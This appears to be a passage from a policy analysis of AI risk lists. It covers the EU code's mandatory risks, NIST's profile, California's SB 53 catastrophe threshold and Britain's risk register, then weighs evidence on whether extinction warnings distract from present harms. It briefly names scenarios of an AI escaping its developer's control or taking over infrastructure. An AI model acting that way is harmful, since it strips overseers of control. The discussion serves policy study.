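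The politicians who had negotiated the Act also objected, writing to the Commission's technology chief that they had never intended to make the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary (Fortune, 2025). *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from children's charities, human rights groups and researchers, responds to another argument, that the shorter list would make compliance easy because many companies already used similar safety frameworks. The signatories reply that only one of those frameworks made a serious attempt to address human rights and child abuse, so copying the companies' lists would turn their omissions into official policy.

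The AI company Hugging Face criticized the list for a different reason. In *EU AI Act*, it objected to the risks selected in the third draft, as it had to those in the first, and wanted companies to focus on more immediate concerns instead of predicting technology years ahead.

The legal question is closer than either side admitted. The wording of the definition favours the drafters, but recital 110, one of the Act's explanatory passages, lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that general-purpose models could pose. This gave the critics good evidence of what the lawmakers meant. Their claim about what the lawmakers had enacted was weaker, because recitals help courts interpret an EU law but can't override its articles.

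The drafters' change of mind is harder to explain. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* already had "specific to high-impact capabilities" as its first criterion, yet it kept discrimination on the mandatory list. Twelve weeks later, the drafters removed discrimination on the basis of the same criterion. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, told Fortune that the political climate may have played a part. Torchio and Goodger report that companies repeatedly threatened not to sign, and cite a warning from a senior Meta official in February 2025, a month before the change. They also mention pressure from the US government, but the news story they cite dates from late April, so it is weak evidence about a decision announced in March. The timing is consistent with industry pressure having mattered, but also with the simpler possibility that the drafters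 reread the definition and found the narrow reading more convincing.

### Why four risks remained

The second draft is the best guide to the drafters' reasons. Besides the legal definition, its criteria favoured risks that develop quickly, set off other harms, are hard to reverse or allow a few people to do great damage. Three more criteria were practical. The risk had to be recognised in major international frameworks, developers had to be able to assess it, and someone had to have shown that it could be at least partly assessed. OpenAI's criteria, published four months later, similarly require harms to be measurable and irreversible.

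Weapons and cyberattacks meet these criteria easily. Loss of control is harder to assess but would be very hard to reverse. The drafters did not publish a score for each risk, so nobody can check how they weighed the criteria.

The criterion of international recognition supports keeping discrimination on the list. The interim International AI Safety Report was one of the frameworks the drafters named. As the civil society letter points out, the report's next edition, in January 2025, treated biased outputs as an established harm and gave new evidence of them. Yoshua Bengio chaired both that report and one of the groups that wrote the code, so the drafters must have known this. Discrimination therefore came off the list because of the first criterion, even though at least one other supported keeping it.

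Manipulation is the most surprising risk to stay on the mandatory list. It is difficult to measure, and OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework three months before the final text appeared. It probably stayed because of the code's definition, which covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, and mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights. With discrimination off the list, manipulation was the only mandatory risk that directly concerned the rights the lawmakers wanted to protect.

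### What a developer must do

The final version of the safety chapter in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives two ways a risk can become subject to the full set of duties. Developers must always treat the four listed risks as systemic. They must also list other candidates under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. The code's examples include discrimination, privacy, mental health, the environment, the concentration of power, and sexual abuse images. Developers then study each candidate and decide whether it is systemic.

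Take a chatbot that might encourage vulnerable users to harm themselves. The risk belongs under public health, and the developer has to consider it. What happens next depends on the developer's conclusion:

| Duty | Listed risk | Unlisted risk that the developer judges systemic | Unlisted risk that the developer judges not systemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain to regulators how it identified the risk | Not needed, because the code has decided | Yes | Yes, as part of describing the process |
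| Write scenarios, test the model, and estimate probability and severity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Set measurable levels of capability, including one the model hasn't reached | Yes | Yes, unless such levels don't suit the risk | No |
| Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | Yes | Yes | No |

The final version drops the two tiers of the earlier drafts, and a developer that judges self-harm to be a systemic risk must now take it nearly as seriously as a cyberattack. In that sense, Torchio and Goodger are right that the final version "does not distinguish between systemic risks". In the third draft, the drafters had made "systemic risk tiers mandatory only for selected systemic risks", as Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* quotes them. But the final text still lists four systemic risks, and the developer still decides whether any others should be treated the same way.

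Adding risks to the mandatory four costs a developer money. The code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 working days for most risks, so a developer that added five would need about 100 more working days of testing, or five more teams working at once. It would also have to justify releasing the model despite each of the five. A company has little reason to add risks voluntarily unless it expects the regulator to challenge it for leaving them out.

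The regulator, the Commission's AI Office, can do so because the developer has to describe how it identified its risks. But Torchio and Goodger point out that the developer need not submit the full report until it releases the model, and they think the office has too few staff. They want discrimination added to the list at the next review, due by 2027. Until then, the Act partly fills the gap by requiring developers to report any *serious incident*, which it defines to include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A developer that never tested for discrimination may therefore still have to report a bad case of it.

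### An American list in alphabetical order

NIST, the US standards institute, published a very different list in July 2024. Its *Generative AI Profile*, a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, names twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including confident but false answers, environmental damage, harmful bias, privacy threats and intellectual property violations. The list is in alphabetical order, which avoids the problem that CDT Europe raised, although chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons still come first because they are listed under "CBRN".

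The profile suggests more than 200 actions for managing the twelve risks, and organisations choose the ones that suit them. Listing a risk doesn't oblige a company to do anything, so companies have little reason to fight to keep one off the list. They had more reason to do so with the European list, where every mandatory risk meant tests, reports and a possible delay. This is probably one reason NIST could list twelve risks while the Europeans ended with four, and it means a longer list isn't necessarily more demanding.

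A voluntary list can still become a political target. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. The instruction concerned the framework, but the subjects it named overlap with three of the profile's twelve entries: information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. In the plan, the White House presented the change as a defence of free speech and did not argue that any of the three risks had become less likely or less severe. Someone comparing lists from before and after such a revision could easily attribute the differences to new evidence rather than to a change of government.

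The framework is voluntary, so removing these references does not change any legal duty. Discrimination in lending would still be illegal, and a bank could still test its loan model for bias. But a customer could no longer cite those passages to pressure a supplier that wanted to skip the test.

### What a single-incident threshold leaves out

American states have taken another approach and written a definition of catastrophe into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they manage *catastrophic risk*. An event has to pass two tests to count. A model must materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

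- given expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the amended version follows California's definition. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. These laws set a much lower threshold for "catastrophic" than the survey by Saeri and colleagues, where it meant over a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. California's threshold for deaths is about 20,000 times lower than the survey's.

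The threshold applies to one incident at a time, so a large harm made up of small incidents never reaches it. These examples are invented:

| Harm during one year | Total | Largest single incident | Over California's threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model acting alone attacks a hospital network | 60 deaths | 60 deaths | Yes |
| A chatbot contributes to suicides | 300 deaths | 1 death | No |
| Gangs run 200,000 scams with cloned voices, at $15,000 each | $3 billion | $15,000 | No |
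| A hiring model rejects applicants because of their ethnicity | 400,000 people | No deaths or lost property | No |
| Messages tailored to each voter swing an election | One government | No deaths or lost property | No |

The second and third harms each exceed the law's threshold in total, and the chatbot causes five times as many deaths as the cyberattack. Lawyers might argue that 200,000 scams run by one system are a single incident. Even then, the scams would probably fail the human oversight test, because the gangs would be directing the system.

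There is a reasonable case for drawing the line this way. A court can establish how much harm one incident caused more easily than it can attribute thousands of separate losses to one model. Other laws already cover fraud and discrimination, and officials have time to step in during a series of small harms, but not after a pathogen is released. The definition works well for deciding which disasters a developer must plan for, but it would be a poor way to decide which harms from AI matter most, because it gives no weight to the 300 suicides.

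### AI in Britain's national risk register

The British government's National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, places emergencies such as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks on a grid of likelihood and impact. In the 2023 edition, the government left AI off the grid and treated it as a *chronic risk*, meaning a long-term problem that gradually wears down the economy, society or national security. It said AI could cause harms such as increased misinformation and weaker economic competitiveness. In July 2025 the government published a separate analysis of 26 chronic risks.

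This makes sense for emergency planners. A hospital needs the same backup generator whether or not the people who attacked the power grid used AI, so the register can list the attack under cyberattacks without mentioning AI. But this means the register's grid can't show AI's total contribution to risk. If AI doubled the likelihood of cyberattacks, fraud and engineered diseases, those three risks would move up the grid and AI still wouldn't appear on it. A minister deciding whether to regulate AI would need to know how much of each movement was due to AI, and the Delphi study doesn't make that comparison either.

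### Counting the risks in laws and policies

Researchers also count which risks governments address. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, for example, has used language models to sort hundreds of AI laws and policies by the categories in its repository. Such counts can reveal subjects that hardly any government has considered, but they are much less useful for measuring how seriously governments take the subjects they mention.

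Counting how many documents mention a risk hides differences in what they require. All four versions of the European code mention discrimination, so each would get one point. But a developer had to assess discrimination under the first two drafts, could ignore it fairly easily under the third, and has to consider it under the final text. California's law could get a point for theft, although it excludes almost every theft that people commit with AI. A more useful count would record, for each risk, whether the document requires anything, of whom, and with what penalty.

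Counting bills also gives different results from counting laws. US state legislators introduced 191 bills on AI in 2023, and 14 became law, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). A count of bills would consist mainly of proposals that failed. The new laws dealt with specific uses. Arizona, Minnesota and Texas legislated on AI in policing, six states limited its use in profiling people, and three acted on generative AI and deepfakes in political advertising.

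These subjects roughly match the worries of the local officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed in 2022 (524 officials) and 2023 (504). Most expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation over the coming decades. The match is only suggestive, because local officials don't vote on state laws, although their rules can serve as models. For instance, Seattle's AI guidelines influenced Washington's state law.

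### Did the lists change anything?

Risk lists most clearly affect developers' duties, because the European code ties duties to its list. Moving discrimination off the mandatory list in March 2025 would have released developers from setting limits for it. The code's text is enough to establish that effect, but it doesn't show whether developers would then behave differently.

It is hard to tell whether the European list influenced companies on three of its four risks. The leading companies were already working on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control before the first draft, and the drafters borrowed from their frameworks. Manipulation is a better test because OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework. Yet the framework it published in 2026 to meet its legal duties covers the same four risks as the code, including manipulation. The European list seems the most likely reason.

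The effect may be shallow, though, because OpenAI's legal framework sets no capability levels for manipulation. The code allows developers to use other criteria instead only for risks outside its list of four, and manipulation is on that list. Signatories can propose equally safe alternatives, so OpenAI may have persuaded the AI Office that its approach is good enough. If it hasn't, the list has led OpenAI to put manipulation back into a company document, but without the capability levels the code requires.

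Evidence that risk lists affect budgets and staff is weaker. Torchio and Goodger urge the AI Office to hire more technical experts and point to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had 250 employees, but they don't suggest that either body's size depends on which risks a list includes. The institute changed its priorities in February 2025, when the government renamed it, set up a team on criminal misuse of AI and said that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. But ministers made that decision and announced the new priorities together, so the list of priorities described the change rather than causing it.

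It is also hard to tell whether risk lists contributed to the growth of American AI legislation. Bills on AI in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, and support for regulation rose among local officials, especially Republicans. Several prominent lists of AI risks appeared in the same period, but so did ChatGPT. Hatz and colleagues note that many analysts attribute the surge in AI regulation to ChatGPT's release, but add that they can't rule out other influences. They did not ask officials whether they had read any list of risks.

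The European code could eventually provide better evidence of whether risk lists change what companies test. Discrimination and manipulation were both on its mandatory list until March 2025, and only manipulation is now. Signatories have to publish summaries of their assessments. If they start testing much more for manipulation but not for discrimination, and the tests at Meta, which refused to sign, don't change in the same way, the list would be the most likely explanation.

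## Whether the order of risks changes public attention

A list of AI risks can change what people pay attention to, even if it has no legal force. Some critics think warnings about extinction have already done damage this way. They hold the *distraction hypothesis*, the claim that attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention to its present harms. If they are right, moving extinction to the top of a list makes action on biased hiring systems and voice-cloning scams less likely, even if the order is correct.

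*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) summarises the criticism that a focus on what future systems might do diverts attention from harms already demonstrated, and that this suits technology companies. The editors of *Nature* made this argument in June 2023, a few weeks after the *Statement on AI Risk*. According to *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), they compared talk of AI doom to a magician's sleight of hand and wrote that it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued along the same lines in *Scientific American*, also in 2023.

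The argument that extinction risk draws attention away from present harms is strongest when it doesn't assume dishonesty. Everyone involved could sincerely believe that extinction matters most, and the people harmed today would still get less attention. Journalists have a reason to prefer extinction because it makes a more dramatic story than a rejected loan application. Politicians can hold a summit about it without upsetting companies over the products they sell today. Companies benefit too, because a rule about superintelligent AI costs them nothing until somebody builds such a system, while a rule about hiring software affects this year's sales.

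Attention could shift from present harms to extinction in people's opinions, in the news or in institutions. Readers of stories about extinction might become less concerned about bias. Editors might give extinction the space they would have given to present harms. Governments, foundations and universities might move money and staff in the same direction. Any of these shifts could happen without the others. For example, a foundation could redirect its grants because two board members had read a book, while public opinion stayed the same.

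Much of the criticism is about institutions. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes a complaint that people worried about extinction are better organised, recruit more students and place more allies in influential positions, and so "hijack" the conversation with regulators and funders. The best evidence, however, is about individual opinion.

### Is attention a fixed quantity?

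According to *agenda-setting* theory, the media affect which issues people think about more than their opinions on those issues. In the study that named the field, published in 1972, McCombs and Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about the main issues in the 1968 presidential election. The issues the voters named closely matched those the news emphasised. The match alone doesn't show that the news influenced the voters, since editors also cover what their readers care about. But if the theory is right, a month of stories about extinction could make even people who doubted every story think of it as a leading issue.

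Whether other issues then lose attention depends partly on how one measures attention. A front page has one lead story, so an issue can take the top spot only by displacing another. The two polls of AI researchers showed that risks compete in surveys when people must name one, but not when they rate each.

Suppose a newspaper ran 100 stories about present AI harms and 10 about extinction last year, and 150 of each this year. The share about present harms fell from 91% to 50%, but their number rose by half. Whether the extinction stories were a distraction depends on how many stories about present harms the paper would have run without them. If it would have run 200, the extinction stories displaced 50. If it would have run 120, they led to 30 more by making editors more interested in AI generally. The extra space might also have come from subjects unrelated to AI. Both sides can cite the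 same trend in coverage because it is consistent with all of these possibilities.

### The headline experiments

An experiment can provide the missing comparison because researchers can randomly assign what each person reads. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results.

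In each study, one group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks. A second group read five about immediate risks, a third read five about the benefits of AI, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across topics.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The three measures were AI's *capability* of causing each outcome, the outcome's *likelihood* within ten years, and the size of its *impact* if it happened. Study 1 used only the capability measure, which asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this wording might mix likelihood with impact, so they asked about those two separately in Study 2 and used all three measures in Study 3.

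The existential headlines had the expected effect on their own subject. On a five-point scale, they raised AI's rated capability of causing existential harm by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The distraction hypothesis predicts that ratings of present harms should have fallen. They mostly rose slightly:

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p |
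|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as a sign that chance is unlikely to explain the result. When researchers test many hypotheses, some are likely to pass that threshold by chance. Among the 27 in Study 2, one would expect one or two to pass (27 × 0.05 = 1.35) even if no headline had any effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values to allow for this.

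The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the best evidence for distraction in these experiments. After adjustment, it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it has a plausible explanation: a biased hiring system may look less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But in the same study, the existential headlines raised the estimated likelihood of present harms by 0.36, though this could easily be chance. If both ratings had started at 7, the two changes would nearly cancel out, with the product of the ratings falling from 49 to 48.4 (7.36 × 6.58).

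Study 3 repeated the question about impact with a larger sample and found a rise of 0.11. Its unadjusted p-value, 0.45, implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4. This range includes a small fall but excludes one of 0.42. Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that they have no consistent evidence of distraction is fair, but the title of their paper is more definite.

Participants in Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Oddly, they rated the impact of the two about equally, although the existential harm was a catastrophe for all of humanity. Perhaps people consider present harms so serious that a ten-point scale leaves too little room to rate existential ones higher. If so, the impact ratings may not detect a change in priorities well.

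The experiments measured what people thought shortly after reading five headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. The participants had also lived through the warnings of 2023, so even the control group wasn't new to the idea. The questionnaire also reminded everyone of present harms by asking about them. In ordinary life, people may stop thinking about biased hiring because nothing brings it to mind, and someone who rates it 8 out of 10 when asked might never mention it to a politician. Hoes and Gilardi had people rank the outcomes in the first two studies, but based their test of distraction on the ratings, which can all rise together.

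They varied which risks people read about, not the order of risks in a list, so their results are only indirect evidence on whether putting extinction first makes a difference. A more direct test would be to show readers the same list in different orders and ask them a week later, in an open question, what worries them about AI. That test still wouldn't show how editors, legislators or foundations respond.

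### A test of campaign messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. They tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages at random, and the person had to pick the most and the least compelling. Each person therefore saw each message about 3.3 times on average.

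Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk came last overall, and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues work on public campaigns at organisations including the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State, and they want to build public demand for AI regulation. They worry about extinction themselves and write that warnings about it moved them to act. The result is a little more credible because it counts against the message that persuaded them, although campaigners also benefit from a finding that calls for a new campaign.

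The small number of messages is a more serious weakness. One unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and three different sentences about extinction might have done better. Picking a message on a screen is also easier than signing a petition. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own jobs as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

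A low score in a forced choice shows only that other messages moved people more, and they may still care about extinction. But it does make it less likely that the subject distracts the public, because a subject that holds little interest can't draw much attention away from anything else. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the *Statement on AI Risk* and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

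### The warnings of September 2026

The risk of extinction from AI got the public's attention in September 2026. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Within days, the heads of three AI companies added warnings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic described "serious" risks, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI could go "very badly", and Elon Musk of xAI recalled his 2014 warning that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

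News outlets then had to explain the danger to readers new to the subject. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) opens its list with AI that escapes human oversight, takes over vital infrastructure and kills millions of people or everyone. In an interview with ABC, Peter Slattery, who led the work on the AI Risk Repository, gave the scenario some credence but stressed how uncertain it was. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University thought the hype about existential risk was "disproportionate to its likelihood of happening".

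Slattery's repository doesn't rank its risks, but a news article has to begin with one of them, and under a headline about "top threats" many readers will assume the first is the biggest. Extinction was also in the news that month, which is a good enough reason for a journalist to start with it but little evidence of how large the risk is.

The coverage also gave writers an occasion to discuss other risks. In Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), a column on financial markets, Duncan Weldon begins with the sudden interest in extinction and spends the rest on overvalued shares and the economy's dependence on AI investment. The column shows how a story about extinction can lead to discussion of a less dramatic risk, though one column proves nothing about the press as a whole. The OECD's monitor, which tracks each type of incident's share of news coverage, could help show whether Weldon's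 column was typical.

Polls from before and after the warnings are hard to compare because they asked different questions. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) on 16 September 2026. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The ten-point gaps between these figures are not good evidence of a steady rise in concern, because someone can be "somewhat concerned" about a potential threat without thinking that humanity's destruction is likely.

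Polls that repeat the same question are a better guide to changes in public concern. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% chose one of the two highest levels of concern. When YouGov (2023) asked again in November, after the *Statement on AI Risk* and the Bletchley summit, the figure was 43%. In a late 2024 survey with the same wording, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, it was 36%. The warnings of 2023 therefore produced no lasting rise in concern in the United States, at least on this question.

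In Britain, by contrast, YouGov (2023) found a ten-point rise that year in the share of people who named AI as a top threat to human survival. Respondents could choose only three causes of extinction, so AI could have gained at the expense of other causes, such as nuclear war. That would not show that extinction risk competes with AI's present harms for attention.

American opinion has since divided along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity has grown from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The gap opened over several years, so the warnings from one September can't fully explain it.

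Quinnipiac asked Americans about ordinary harms from AI both before and after the warnings, so its polls can help test whether the warnings distracted people from those harms. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. If the warnings had distracted people, this figure should have fallen. Other events between March and September might have offset a fall, so the evidence is useful but weak.

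Worry about jobs had also been growing while warnings about extinction became more common. Earlier in the year, Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 73% in 2025. After the September warnings, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) still described Americans as concerned that AI may take jobs, and the October poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported also suggests this concern persisted.

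When Quinnipiac also asked people which of two dangers concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Even after two weeks of heavy coverage, then, most people were less concerned about the threat that ABC listed first. Without an earlier answer to the same question, there is no way to tell whether the coverage had raised the 33%. These polls also can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the AI cyberattacks that companies were disclosing at the same time.

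### Money, staff and official agendas

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assess the distraction argument by setting out its premises. In their reconstruction, its premises are that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future, and that these effects distract from present harms. They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would reduce attention to present harms.

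They find little support for the causal claims. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives are prominent in AI policy debates, as they are in many industries, but executives in those industries have usually played down risks rather than exaggerated them. Politicians have kept working on present harms. For example, in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

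Swoboda and colleagues call the argument "largely unsupported" but concede that some distraction is possible. For example, a developer worried about bias might have its staff clean training data, while one worried about extinction might consider that work useless, and the same person cannot work on both risks at once.

Their case relies heavily on examples, and one of them is now outdated because California passed a law on catastrophic risk the following year. One of the philosophers, Risto Uuk, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The bigger problem is that hardly anyone has looked for a causal link, so the lack of evidence for one is only weak evidence against it.

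A 2023 review by Grunewald found that search interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown after that spring's warnings, and that foundations were still funding organisations that work on present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud and job losses. The Bletchley summit gave more of its time to extreme risks, though its organisers could reasonably say that an international meeting should deal with global dangers.

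These trends suggest that interest in present harms didn't collapse. As in the newspaper example, though, they can't rule out that it grew more slowly than it otherwise would have, because interest in almost everything about AI was rising in 2023. The review also covered only about half a year, and many grants take longer than that to change.

Official agendas may hide harms in a way that opinion ratings and search data would not reveal. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, report an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Suppose a government sets up a team to test models for weapons and cyberattacks. After three years, the team has detailed figures on both but none on discrimination. Discrimination will then look like a minor problem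 to a minister who asks for the evidence, partly because nobody funded work to measure it. Public concern about discrimination could stay the same throughout those three years.

Freire and colleagues seem right that the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis about individuals, but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Researchers could study this by comparing the budgets and staff that agencies and foundations gave to each risk before and after 2023, ideally using similar bodies that took no interest in extinction as a comparison group. This would be difficult because many grants and jobs cover several risks.

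Even complete accounts wouldn't end the dispute, because "distraction" implies that the new subject deserves less attention than the old one. Price, a philosopher, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk to the human species. On that view, if money did move from work on bias to work on extinction, some of the move could be justified. The principle doesn't determine how much, and Price wants people to work on both kinds of risk.

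Bristow and colleagues attribute much of the quarrel to disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is. Suppose a foundation moves $10 million from research on biased lending to research on loss of control. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% may call this a correction, while someone who puts it near zero will call it a distraction, even though both agree on where the money went.
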